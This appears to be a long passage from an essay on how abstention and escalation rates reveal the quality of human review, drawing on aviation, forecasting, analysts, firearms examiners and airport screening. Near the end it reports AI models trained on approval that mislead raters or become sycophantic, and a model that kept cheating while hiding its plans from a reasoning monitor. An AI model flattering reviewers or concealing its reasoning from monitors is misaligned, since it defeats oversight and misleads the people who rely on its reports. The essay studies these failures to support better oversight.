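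A new rule would also change the compliance rate. Suppose that between 500 and 300 feet, crews correct half of the 40 unstable approaches, and the usual 1.2 go-arounds all come from the other half. Under the new rule, only 20 approaches count as unstable, so compliance doubles to 6 per cent even though every crew has flown as before. An airline would have to apply the new limits to its old recordings before it could claim an improvement.

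Some rules are also harder to monitor than others. *Stabilised Approach*, a reference article, says that automated tracking becomes impossible if airlines set different heights for good and bad visibility. That claim seems too strong, because the Commercial Aviation Safety Team matched flight recordings with archived weather reports. But a single height would let an airline measure compliance from the recordings alone.

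### Promising not to blame the crew

Under a no-blame go-around policy, an airline promises not to punish crews for abandoning a landing. Blajev and Curtis recommend such policies, as does AIN. They reason that a crew worried about explaining a delay may land when it shouldn't.

There is little evidence that the promise changes behaviour. No published study seems to have compared compliance before and after an airline adopted such a policy. In the pilot survey, only 3 to 7 per cent of each group said their company reprimanded crews for going around, and most expected the company's support. Fear of punishment therefore can't explain most unstable landings. No-blame policies may be one reason so few pilots fear a reprimand, but removing that fear has not been enough to stop unstable landings.

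Differences between airlines may offer a better clue. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that compliance varied most from one airline to another, and called for research into whether training or culture was responsible. Some airlines achieve nearly full compliance, but how they do it will remain unclear until someone does that research.

The same promise could help a clerk who has doubts but fears blame for a late payment, though not one who believes a forged invoice is genuine.

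### What AI review lacks

A flight recording shows whether an approach was unstable even if the crew landed, but a log of approved payments does not show which were fraudulent. To calculate something like a compliance rate, a company would have to specify in advance which payments clerks must hold back, such as any above €10,000 to a new bank account. Software could then check every payment against the rule, including those that caused no trouble. This would give the company far more cases to learn from than investigating failed escalations after a fraud.

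Such a rate would still measure compliance with the rules, and the catch rate could be much lower. In the study of runway excursions, 52 per cent of those on landing followed stable approaches. The trouble began only during the landing, so perfect compliance at the earlier checks would not have prevented these excursions.

If software can recognise the payments that clerks must hold back, it can also hold them back itself. The company would then need clerks mainly for cases that no rule describes, and it has no equivalent of the flight recorder for those cases.

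## Forecasting: choosing which questions to answer

Participants in forecasting tournaments give probabilities for events such as an election result or a ceasefire. They too usually choose which questions to answer, but the organisers eventually learn the answer to every question, including the ones a forecaster skipped. Someone who forecasts 40 of 100 questions has abstained 60 times, although her record contains only the 40 forecasts.

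### Skipping questions to improve a score

Many tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 60 per cent, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that, in general, a forecaster who knows the true probability q and reports it has an expected score of q × (1 − q).

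Suppose a tournament has ten yes-or-no questions, and a forecaster knows that five have a 95 per cent chance of "yes" and five have a 60 per cent chance. Her expected score is 0.0475 on each of the first five and 0.24 on each of the others. If she answers all ten, her average is about 0.144. If she answers only the first five, it falls to about 0.048, a third as much. Skipping the less certain questions moves her along her risk-coverage curve but doesn't improve the curve, because she knows no more than before.

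The incentive to skip questions gets stronger as her score improves. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average of p × (1 − p), where p is below one half, should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. With an average of 0.144, she should skip anything between about 17 and 83 per cent, and with an average of 0.0475, anything between 5 and 95 per cent. At that point a forecast of 60 per cent would hurt her average even if the event happened, because it would score 0.16.

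The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score on a question by reporting what she really believes. But this applies only to the questions she answers, so she could still improve her average by skipping hard ones. Similarly, if a company judged clerks by the share of their decisions that turned out to be right, a clerk could improve her record by escalating every difficult payment.

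### Better forecasters answer more questions

*An IRT forecasting model* warns that people tend to choose questions that look easy or that fall within their expertise, so their average scores usually make them look more skilled than they are. Their choices may also contain useful information. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) investigated this in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, using data from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament.

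They started from a psychometric model, which estimates people's ability from their answers, and added which questions each person chose to answer. Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad forecasters did, and these choices helped to estimate ability even after the model accounted for the forecasts themselves.

In this tournament, frequent abstention was a sign of lower skill. The weaker forecasters may still have been right to abstain given their limits, just as the less skilled radiologists sensibly diagnosed pneumonia more often. Good forecasters may also have answered more questions because they were more committed, or become good by answering many.

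The tournament's rules could have produced the same pattern. The Good Judgment Project gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of the group members who answered it, so forecasters gained by answering whenever they expected to beat the median. Good forecasters should expect that more often than bad ones.

### Crowds that choose their questions

Skipping questions can improve an individual's score without helping anyone who needs the answers. But it may help a group if the people who skip a question would have got it wrong. *Metacognitively Wise Crowds* (Bennett, 2020) reports experiments on this, which Bennett first published in 2018 with Aaron Benjamin, Percy Mistry and Mark Steyvers.

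In the first experiment, 166 people recruited online each saw 100 general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Asia or North America is the larger continent. Half the participants got an easy set and half a hard one. They rated the difficulty of 20 questions at a time, then answered five of them. Some participants chose their five, while others got five at random. Everyone left 75 questions unanswered, so the abstention rate was the same in every group and only the choice of questions differed.

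The second experiment used the easy set again, with 118 new participants, and allowed some of them to answer as many questions as they liked. They answered 44 on average. The table compares the accuracy of individuals with that of the group's majority answer:

| | Individuals, assigned questions | Individuals, chosen questions | Majority, assigned questions | Majority, chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
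| Easy questions, 25 each | 67.3% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 82.5% |
| Hard questions, 25 each | 48.6% | 53.9% | 46.0% | 58.5% |
| Easy questions again, 25 each | 69.2% | 83.8% | 78.5% | 76.0% |
| Easy questions again, any number | 69.2% | 82.8% | 78.5% | 82.0% |

On the easy questions, choice helped individuals more than it helped the group. Individuals gained partly by picking easier questions, as the forecaster did in the Brier example. The group could not gain this way, because the majority's score covers all 100 questions and counts a question that nobody answered as half right. In the first experiment, seven of the easy questions got no answers. Even if all seven counted as wrong, the choosers' majority would have been right on 79 per cent of the questions, compared with 73 per cent for people with assigned questions.

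The evidence that letting people choose their questions improves the majority answer is weak, and in one comparison the choosers' majority did slightly worse. The average share of correct answers to each question is a more sensitive measure and gives clearer evidence of a benefit. It rose from 67.4 to 79.1 per cent on the easy questions in the first experiment, and from 68.6 to 76.1 per cent in the second when people could answer any number of questions.

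Participants seem to have used knowledge about themselves as well as about the questions. They mostly chose questions that everyone found easy. But when participants rated a question as easier than others did, they chose it 38 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

This kind of abstention helps a group only if people can judge what they know. Bennett expects it to do harm when people tend to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, as they were on the deceptive questions in Koriat and Goldsmith's memory experiments.

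A group also needs its members to avoid different questions. In Bennett's simulations, when questions varied more in difficulty, individuals who chose their own questions became more accurate but the group became less accurate, because everyone avoided the same hard questions. Assigning one person to answer each question that nobody had chosen solved much of this problem. Similarly, a company that lets every clerk decline a confusing payment needs a rule about who must eventually deal with it.

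Letting people choose their questions may help less in real forecasting than in trivia. Bennett worked on a team in a forecasting competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The participants could research a question after choosing it, so what they knew beforehand may have mattered less. For the first seven weeks they chose freely, and 54 per cent of their forecasts went to a quarter of the 111 questions. Some of the other questions had only five forecasters after a week.

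The extra forecasts on popular questions added little. In a simulation on the 18 questions with known outcomes, the team could have limited each question to 75 forecasts, discarding about half of the total, and its Brier score would have worsened only from 0.378 to 0.381. (The competition used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2.)

From the eighth week, the team let people choose new questions only from the ten with the fewest forecasters. Its combined forecasts scored 0.040 worse than those of a comparison group that kept free choice before the change, and 0.026 better afterwards. It is unclear whether restricting choice helped, because the statistical test was inconclusive and the questions before and after the change were different.

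### Analysts who stop covering a company

A forecaster who skips a trivia question probably doesn't know the answer. But stock analysts, who publish profit forecasts and advise investors to buy or sell shares, may go silent because they know something bad about a company. The classic study of this is McNichols and O'Brien's *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (1997). It included 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, covering 3,774 companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997).

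Analysts tended to start covering a company when their information was favourable and to stop when it was unfavourable. Companies they had just added earned a higher return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment) than those they already covered. Companies they dropped earned a lower return, and companies that none of them covered earned the lowest.

Analysts have several reasons to avoid publishing bad news. Any client might act on advice to buy a share, but only those who already own it can easily act on advice to sell. A critical report may also annoy the company's managers, who supply information and may hire the analyst's firm as their bank.

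Suppose ten analysts follow a company. Six expect it to earn €1.10 per share and four expect €0.60, so the average forecast is €0.90. If the four pessimists withdraw their forecasts, the published average rises to €1.10, although nobody has changed their mind. The same could happen with three clerks who review large payments. One might suspect that a payment is fraudulent but decline to decide because she fears the executive who requested it. If the other two approved it, the log would show unanimous approval among those who decided.

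Scherbina (2008), in *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance*, measured the proportion of analysts who stopped revising their annual profit forecasts for a company. A higher proportion predicted disappointing profits and a fall in the share price around the earnings announcement. This abstention rate is a useful signal about the company, but it doesn't show how carefully the analysts did their job.

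Shi and Yang (2024), in *The Truth of Silence*, found a similar pattern in China between 2010 and 2023. Only 0.13 per cent of almost 870,000 analyst reports recommended selling. They measured silence by the average time since each brokerage's last report on a company. Shares in the tenth of companies with the longest silence lost 0.28 per cent a month on average, while those in the tenth with the shortest silence gained 0.71 per cent.

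Some analysts may have been silent because they were busy, so Shi and Yang looked for companies that analysts had visited during the silence. The monthly gap in returns between the least and most silent groups was 1.08 percentage points for visited companies and 0.95 for the others. They take this as evidence that the silence was deliberate, but the gaps are so similar that the comparison does little to rule out inattention. Silence could also lower a share price by itself, because investors pay less attention to a company when nobody writes about it.

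Missing forecasts can mislead researchers too. Earlier work concluded that analysts keep their forecasts too close to the industry median, a bias called anchoring. In *Do analysts really anchor?*, Ashour and Hao (2019) found this pattern mainly among companies with the worst credit ratings. They attribute it to analysts who dropped those companies instead of publishing low forecasts.

Analysts sometimes have a reason to leave out good news instead. WashU's *Stock analysts accentuate the negative so firms can achieve more positives* (2019) describes research on analysts who keep good news out of their profit forecasts, so that companies can beat the forecasts, and tell clients the news in other ways. An investor can't interpret an omission without knowing what the analyst stood to gain from it.

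### What an unanswered question should score

Tournament organisers can change these incentives through the score they give to a skipped question. They can, for example, compare each forecast with the crowd's, so that forecasters gain less by picking easy questions. But if they average the results over answered questions only, people still have a reason to skip. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a good forecaster who knows that an event will not happen when the crowd gives it a 5 per cent chance. Her forecast of zero beats the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Good forecasters typically beat the crowd by more than 0.05, so giving a perfect answer would lower her average.

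Adding up the differences instead of averaging them removes that problem, because a skipped question then counts as zero and any improvement on the crowd increases the total. But it also gives people a reason to answer questions they know nothing about. Suppose two forecasters give 20 and 80 per cent. Whatever happens, one scores 0.64 and the other 0.04, an average of 0.34. Someone who copies the crowd's average forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25, which beats the average score by 0.09. Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying never does worse than the average member of the crowd, so it is always at least as good as skipping the question.

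Copied forecasts make the crowd's average slower to respond to news, because they add weight to old opinions. A clerk who had to decide every payment could similarly copy the AI system's recommendation whenever she had no view. Her abstention rate would be zero even though the copied decisions added no check on the system.

Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, has tried several scoring rules. According to its *Scores FAQ*, tournaments now use the sum of "Peer scores", which compare each person's forecasts with everyone else's. A skipped question counts as zero. A participant's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of her total, so doubling a positive total quadruples her claim on the prize pool. These rules encourage people to answer every question, and to answer early, because the score also depends on how long a forecast has been in place. To discourage copying, many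 tournament questions hide the crowd's forecast at first.

Metaculus also wanted a ranking for people who concentrate on fewer questions. When it tried ranking them by average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then tried a minimum of 30 questions, and the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. The final rule brings anyone with fewer than 40 questions up to 40 by adding imaginary questions with a score of zero. Someone who averages +40 on five questions therefore has a final score of +5.

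After 40 questions, the ranking still gives people a reason to skip any question likely to lower their average. Metaculus has considered letting forecasters choose whether a question counts towards this ranking. They would have to decide before their first forecast on the question and could not change their decision later. This would let them contribute to the crowd's forecast on a difficult question without risking their rank.

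### A blank and a forecast of 50 per cent

None of these rules distinguishes a forecaster who never looked at a question from one who studied it and concluded that the evidence was insufficient, because both leave a blank. No published tournament seems to have tested a separate "insufficient evidence" answer.

A forecast of 50 per cent is a poor substitute for skipping a question. Both score zero on Metaculus's "Baseline score", which compares forecasts with chance, but they affect the crowd's forecast differently. If four people say 90 per cent and a fifth skips the question, their simple average is 90 per cent, but it falls to 82 if the fifth enters 50 per cent to express ignorance.

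Under the Peer score, that 50 per cent counts as a disagreement with the other four. The fifth person loses about 59 points if the event happens and gains about 161 if it doesn't. If the others are right that the chance is 90 per cent, she should expect to lose about 37 points, whereas she would lose nothing by leaving the question blank.

A probability also doesn't show whether more evidence would help. Someone can say 50 per cent about a coin toss and have nothing left to find out. A clerk might say 50 per cent about a payment because she hasn't yet called the supplier, and one call could settle the matter. A company that wants to know why its reviewers hesitate could ask them for both a probability and the information most likely to change it.

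People often answer questions they have no possible basis for answering, even when they are explicitly allowed to opt out. In two further experiments, Bennett mixed six impossible questions, such as one about the symptoms of an invented disease, with 94 ordinary ones. Participants could opt out of any question, but they answered 57 per cent of the impossible ones in the first experiment and about 75 per cent in the second. Participants who gave a confidence rating when they opted out, on either kind of question, put their chance of being right at about 55 per cent on average, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options.

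Participants who skipped more of the impossible questions were also more accurate on the ordinary ones. This may be partly because they also skipped more ordinary questions, and so answered an easier set. But when Bennett compared results question by question in the first experiment, the seven people who skipped all six impossible questions did better than the full group on 70 per cent of the ordinary ones. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, and only two people in the second experiment skipped all six.

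## How the rate can be gamed or misread

Forecasters can improve their average scores by skipping hard questions, and firearms examiners can improve their error rates in a similar way. Examiners compare microscopic marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. They answer "identification" if they conclude that it did, "elimination" if they conclude that it did not, and "inconclusive" if they cannot tell. Researchers disagree about how to count inconclusive answers, and the choice affects how reliable the method looks in court.

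### Five error rates from one experiment

The FBI and Ames Laboratory study shows how much depends on the choice. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, report how 173 volunteers did on bullets and cartridge cases from known guns. In 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns, examiners made 20 wrong identifications and 961 correct eliminations, and answered "inconclusive" 1,861 times. In 1,405 comparisons of bullets from the same gun, they made 1,076 correct identifications and 41 wrong eliminations, and answered "inconclusive" 288 times. Those counts produce very different error rates:

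| How inconclusive answers count | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Left out | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| As half wrong | 33.4% | 13.2% |
| As wrong | 66.2% | 23.4% |
| As eliminations | 0.7% | 23.4% |

Monson and colleagues count inconclusive answers as correct, which gives the lowest error rates. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, explain the weakness of that method with an imaginary examiner who answers "inconclusive" every time and so has an error rate of zero, despite being useless. Epstein (2020) quotes Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich, two critics of such studies, on a real study in which 98.3 per cent of decisions were inconclusive, so at most 1.7 per cent could have been wrong.

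Leaving the inconclusive answers out can be just as misleading. Some laboratories do not let examiners rule out a gun on microscopic marks alone, so their examiners have to answer "inconclusive" when bullets from two guns of the same model look different. In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) looked separately at examiners in the FBI study who never made such eliminations. With the inconclusive answers left out, these examiners' error rate on bullets from different guns was 100 per cent, because their only definite answers were a few wrong identifications. With the inconclusive answers counted as correct, it was 0.4 per cent.

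Dror and Scurich proposed judging each inconclusive answer by whether the evidence contained enough information for a definite one. A panel of experts, or the majority of a study's participants, would decide. But the majority can be wrong. Monson and colleagues describe a palm-print study in which 45 identifications contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of the 45.

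In 2020, Hofmann, Vanderplas and Carriquiry compared four of the five ways of counting (all but half credit). CSAFE's *Treatment of Inconclusives in the AFTE Range of Conclusions* (2020), a summary from the research centre that funded them, reports that errors of the whole process were more common than errors by examiners. The process can fail without anyone making a mistake, for example when a gun leaves poor marks. Swofford and colleagues would publish how often examiners gave each of the three answers instead of a single error rate, with separate figures for same-gun and different-gun comparisons. An organisation could publish its rates of approval, rejection and abstention separately for good and bad cases, if it knew which cases were bad.

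### Poor evidence or cautious examiners

Examiners reply that some evidence is insufficient. A bullet may hit a wall, corrode or pick up dirt, and a barrel may wear until its marks change. Monson and colleagues, who all work for the FBI Laboratory, argue that an examiner who can't tell should say so instead of guessing. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) defends inconclusive answers with decision theory, much as Chow's rule justifies abstaining when either definite answer is too risky.

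The type of gun alone can change the rate of inconclusive answers a great deal. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), 228 examiners compared cartridge cases from two models of pistol. When the same gun had fired both cases, examiners answered "inconclusive" 12.3 per cent of the time for the Beretta and 0.7 per cent for the HiPoint. The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) found more inconclusive answers for damaged bullets and for one model of Glock, and warned against quoting an overall rate without these details.

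Examiners also differ in how readily they answer "inconclusive", so poor evidence does not explain the whole rate. Luby and Kadane estimate how much of it comes from the examiners. For example, eight examiners might each compare the same four pairs of bullets, with a quarter of all their answers inconclusive. The examiners are the cause if two of them answer "inconclusive" every time and the other six never do, whereas one pair is the cause if all eight answer "inconclusive" on that pair and decide the other three.

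Real results lie in between. Luby and Kadane calculate the inconclusive rate for each examiner and each pair, then the variance of those rates among examiners and among pairs. The examiners' share is their variance divided by the sum of the two. In a fingerprint study, the examiners' share was 6.5 per cent for prints from the same finger and 15.5 per cent for prints from different fingers. In the FBI's bullet study, among examiners who sometimes made eliminations from microscopic marks, it was 53 per cent for the same gun and 74 per cent for different guns. Adjusting for examiners having seen different bullets changed those figures to 37 and 87 per cent.

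The fingerprint and bullet results may not be directly comparable. The bullets came from a few models of gun and one brand of ammunition, so they may have varied less in difficulty than the fingerprints did, which would raise the examiners' share. The method also can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. If all the examiners gave up on a bullet with good marks, the method would attribute their decisions to the bullet.

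In the 2026 commentary *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, Biedermann objects to treating the examiners' share of inconclusive answers as potential errors, because that assumes the examiners should have answered differently. Biedermann accepts that the proportion of inconclusive answers describes how assertive an examiner is. A company could compare how assertive its clerks are by giving several of them the same 50 payments. If one clerk queried 20 and another queried none, the payments could not explain the difference.

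An examiner can lower her error rate by answering "inconclusive" more often, without getting any better at telling matches from non-matches. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains that the inconclusive option creates two thresholds, one for identification and one for elimination, with everything in between left undecided. *A call for open science in forensics* criticises the FBI study because each examiner chose where to set these thresholds. Suppose two examiners are equally good at telling matches from non-matches (a d′ of 2). The cautious one answers "inconclusive" 48 per cent of the time, and gets 2 per cent of all comparisons wrong and 50 per cent right. The bolder one answers "inconclusive" 24 per cent of the time, and gets 7 per cent wrong and 69 per cent right. Which one a court should prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

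Inconclusive answers can also contain information about the truth. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 36 per cent of comparisons involving different guns and 6.5 per cent of those involving the same gun. The answer was therefore evidence that the guns were different. Because that could help a defendant, Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results. Likewise, a finance director should not assume that a queried payment is as likely to be genuine as any other.

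### Answering differently when tested

Examiners may abstain more when they know someone is checking them. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that, in a survey, firearms examiners described about 20 per cent of their ordinary cases as inconclusive, whereas the rate in studies has exceeded 50 per cent. An examiner who suspects that a case is a test can avoid a recorded error by answering "inconclusive".

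That comparison is weak evidence, because the bullets in studies may be harder to judge. The FBI study deliberately used guns and ammunition that leave poor marks. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* also warns that the respondents were volunteers describing their own work from memory.

Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has mixed test items into its examiners' ordinary work. Examiners who spotted one earned a gift card, and those who mistook a real case for a test paid the director a dollar. According to Undark, 3 of 11 examiners recognised test items, one because a gun smelled too old. In 2025, Scurich and the laboratory's staff reported that examiners were 43.5 per cent more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had recognised the test.

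The tests that examiners recognised were not a random sample, so those items may also have been harder to judge. The laboratory is small, and Guyll is among those who think the data can't support firm conclusions. The journal that published the analysis had opened an investigation by March 2026 after receiving complaints. Knowing that they are being tested can't be the only reason examiners have high rates. *Blind testing in firearms*, an earlier report on the Houston programme, found that 61.8 per cent of results for bullets were inconclusive, compared with 21.5 per cent for cartridge cases, although examiners were not supposed to know about either kind of test.

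If clerks react to scrutiny the same way, a company that announces an audit of its payment reviews may see more escalations that month. The increase would not prove that the clerks had been careless before, and it may not last.

### When the rate becomes a target

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. An abstention rate is informative as long as clerks abstain because something about a payment bothers them. If their bonuses depend on the rate, they have a reason to abstain that is unrelated to the payment.

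Suppose a company tells each clerk to hold back at least 5 per cent of payments for the finance director to review. A clerk who has real doubts about 10 of her 1,000 payments must find another 40 to meet the target. The easiest choice is to hold payments the director will release at once, such as the monthly rent. If 4 of the 10 payments she doubts are fraudulent, the share of held payments that are fraudulent falls from 40 per cent to 8 per cent. She catches no more fraud than before, and the director has five times as many cases to read.

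The share of escalations that uncover a problem is therefore worth tracking. It falls when clerks escalate good payments to fill a quota, but it also falls when the AI system improves and fewer payments are bad. To tell these causes apart, the company has to look at what clerks are escalating. If they escalate routine payments, such as rent paid to the same landlord for six years, that suggests they are filling a quota.

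Asking for evidence is an even easier way to meet the target, because a clerk can request a delivery note and never open it. Software can record whether she opened the note and whether she approved the payment before the note arrived. But opening the note is weak evidence that she considered it if she approves every payment regardless of the reply.

Clerks can also change the rate by changing what counts as a case. If a clerk queries 10 of 1,000 invoices, her rate is 1 per cent. If she splits those 10 invoices into five parts each and queries every part, she has 50 queries among 1,040 cases, and her rate is 4.8 per cent. Relabelling cases can raise or lower the rate. For example, a manager who wants fewer escalations can have clerks mark doubtful invoices as "returned for correction", which takes them out of the count.

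English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but they varied widely in how many calls they labelled life-threatening. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Bevan and Hood report that some services put fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50 per cent. Unclear definitions may account for much of this range, but they also make gaming easy to hide.

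People may also defer to protect themselves, even when they have no target to meet. A clerk who escalates every payment requested by a board member may have no doubts about them but want someone else's name on the approval. Her escalations will then depend more on the requester's importance than on anything unusual in the file. If she says she would confidently have approved a payment herself, she probably escalated it to protect herself. Others may choose "unsure" to save effort, as some survey respondents choose "no opinion".

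If an upper limit allows clerks to escalate no more than 5 per cent of payments a month, a clerk who has used up her allowance by the 20th has to approve or reject any payment that worries her after that. The monthly total would look normal, but the daily figures would show that her escalations had stopped.

### Pressure to sign off

Organisations often discourage abstention without capping it. An escalation may take three days, annoy the director or require a long form. At the Houston laboratory, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has to explain why, and a second examiner checks the answer. These requirements may deter honest abstentions as well as careless ones.

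Employers can also ask staff directly to keep their decisions close to the software's output. In November 2023, the medical news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had told employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 per cent of the length an algorithm predicted. The company replied that the tool was a guide and did not decide what insurance would cover. Under such a target, a low rate of disagreement would be weak evidence that employees thought the predictions were right.

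The best-known case of near-automatic sign-off is Cigna, another American health insurer. Its software flagged bills for tests and treatments that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, according to internal documents, doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 at a time in about ten seconds.

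Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process used simple sorting technology to speed up payment for common, inexpensive tests and treatments, and that no one was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. A refusal at that stage could still leave the patient with the bill.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At one minute each, they would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 15 people working full time for two months. The software may have matched the codes correctly in nearly every case, but it was then deciding the claims, and the doctor's signature added no check. The time per case shows this much more clearly than the abstention rate could.

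### AI output that wins approval

An AI system can also lower the abstention rate, even without intending to deceive anyone, by producing work that people are less likely to question. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. If the raters overlook an error, training rewards the answer that contains it.

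In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge either a computer program or an answer to a question about a long text. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

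Those results are now in doubt. A review of the code, published on the forum LessWrong in 2025, attributed much of the effect to bugs that made the training unrealistic. When the reviewers corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. The models were also much weaker than today's, so even if the experiments had been sound, the size of the effect would be a poor guide to current systems.

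Training on approval has caused trouble in a real product, however. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Trials with users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The ratings did not reveal a problem that people had noticed but could not describe exactly. An option to abstain is meant to capture this kind of doubt.

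Training can also teach a model to get past an automated monitor. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, also from 2025, Baker and colleagues used one AI model to monitor the reasoning another wrote down while working on programming tasks. They penalised the monitored model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. Anyone counting the monitor's alarms would have seen them fall and might have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

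Work from 2026 suggests that convincing output does not always lower the rate. The AI overseers in *Beyond Accuracy*, for example, rejected correct work more often when it came with a long, rigorous-looking explanation. No published study seems to have measured whether training on people's approvals makes human reviewers abstain less.

A company could create the problem itself by training its payment agent on clerks' past decisions. If the training rewarded every payment that passed without a query, the agent might learn to give a fluent explanation for each new bank account. Clerks would then query fewer payments, whether or not the accounts were genuine. To find out why, the company could have clerks judge errors made by the old and new versions of the agent, without telling them which version made which. If the clerks missed more of the new version's errors, its explanations would be the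 likely cause.

### Telling the causes apart

Each of these causes can push the abstention rate up or down, and most leave some other trace that a company can look for:

| Possible cause | How it could raise the rate | How it could lower the rate | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | More unfamiliar or incomplete cases arrive | More routine cases arrive | The rate within each type of case stays the same |
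| System quality | The AI system makes more errors | The AI system makes fewer errors | An independent check of a random sample, including approved cases, finds more or fewer errors |
| Persuasive output | Long explanations give reviewers more to doubt | Errors look more plausible | Reviewers respond differently to old and new versions of the output when the errors are equally serious |
| Threshold | A scandal makes reviewers nervous | Complaints about delays make them bolder | On cases with known answers, catches and false alarms rise or fall together |
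| Workload | Tired reviewers pass cases on | Tired reviewers approve without reading | The rate and the time per case differ between busy and quiet hours |
| Staffing | New reviewers are unsure of themselves | Cautious reviewers leave | Reviewers who were there throughout have not changed |
| Interface | An "unsure" button makes abstaining easier | A compulsory form makes it harder | Reviewers assigned at random to the old or new screen abstain at different rates |
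| Targets | Reviewers escalate harmless cases to meet a minimum | Reviewers stop escalating when they reach a limit | Individual rates cluster just above the minimum or just below the limit |

Several causes can affect the rate at once and cancel out. Suppose clerks review 800 routine payments and 200 to new suppliers, and query 2 per cent of the routine ones and 17 per cent of the others. That makes 50 queries, a rate of 5 per cent. The next month, they review 600 routine payments and 400 to new suppliers. If they were as careful as before, they would query 80. But they are overworked, and query only 1.25 per cent of the routine payments and about 10.6 per cent of the others. The rate is again 5 per cent, although the clerks are more than a third less likely to query either kind of payment.

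## Planted cases, second reviews and other companion measures

To interpret a steady 5 per cent, a company needs to know what share of payments are bad, how many of the bad ones its clerks catch and how many good ones they hold up. It can estimate the catch rate by planting bad cases, as airports do.

### Threat images in airport X-rays

At many airports, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, a practice called threat image projection. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. If it was, she examines the X-ray again with the planted image removed. If not, staff inspect the bag further. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose catch rate on these images is too low.

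In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software planted an image in 2.9 per cent of bags. The researchers compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items. An increase of one standard deviation in the planted-image score raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half, which would take a screener from the average detection rate of 79 per cent to about 85 per cent.

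Screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a screener who catches 90 per cent of planted images may not stop 90 per cent of real weapons. Some of the images may be too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners judged that 34 per cent of a sample had visible artefacts, showed an implausible scene or both. Planted images are therefore better for comparing screeners, or one year with the next, than for measuring the share of real weapons caught.

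Comparing individual screeners takes many images. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Decisions with consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images. A clerk who reviews 1,000 payments a month, 3 per cent of them planted, would need about seven months to see 214 planted payments.

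The number of images needed to measure performance reliably rose as screeners' scores improved. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first half-year but 189 in the last, because nearly everyone was scoring well and there were fewer real differences between screeners to detect. It is unclear whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the stock of images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

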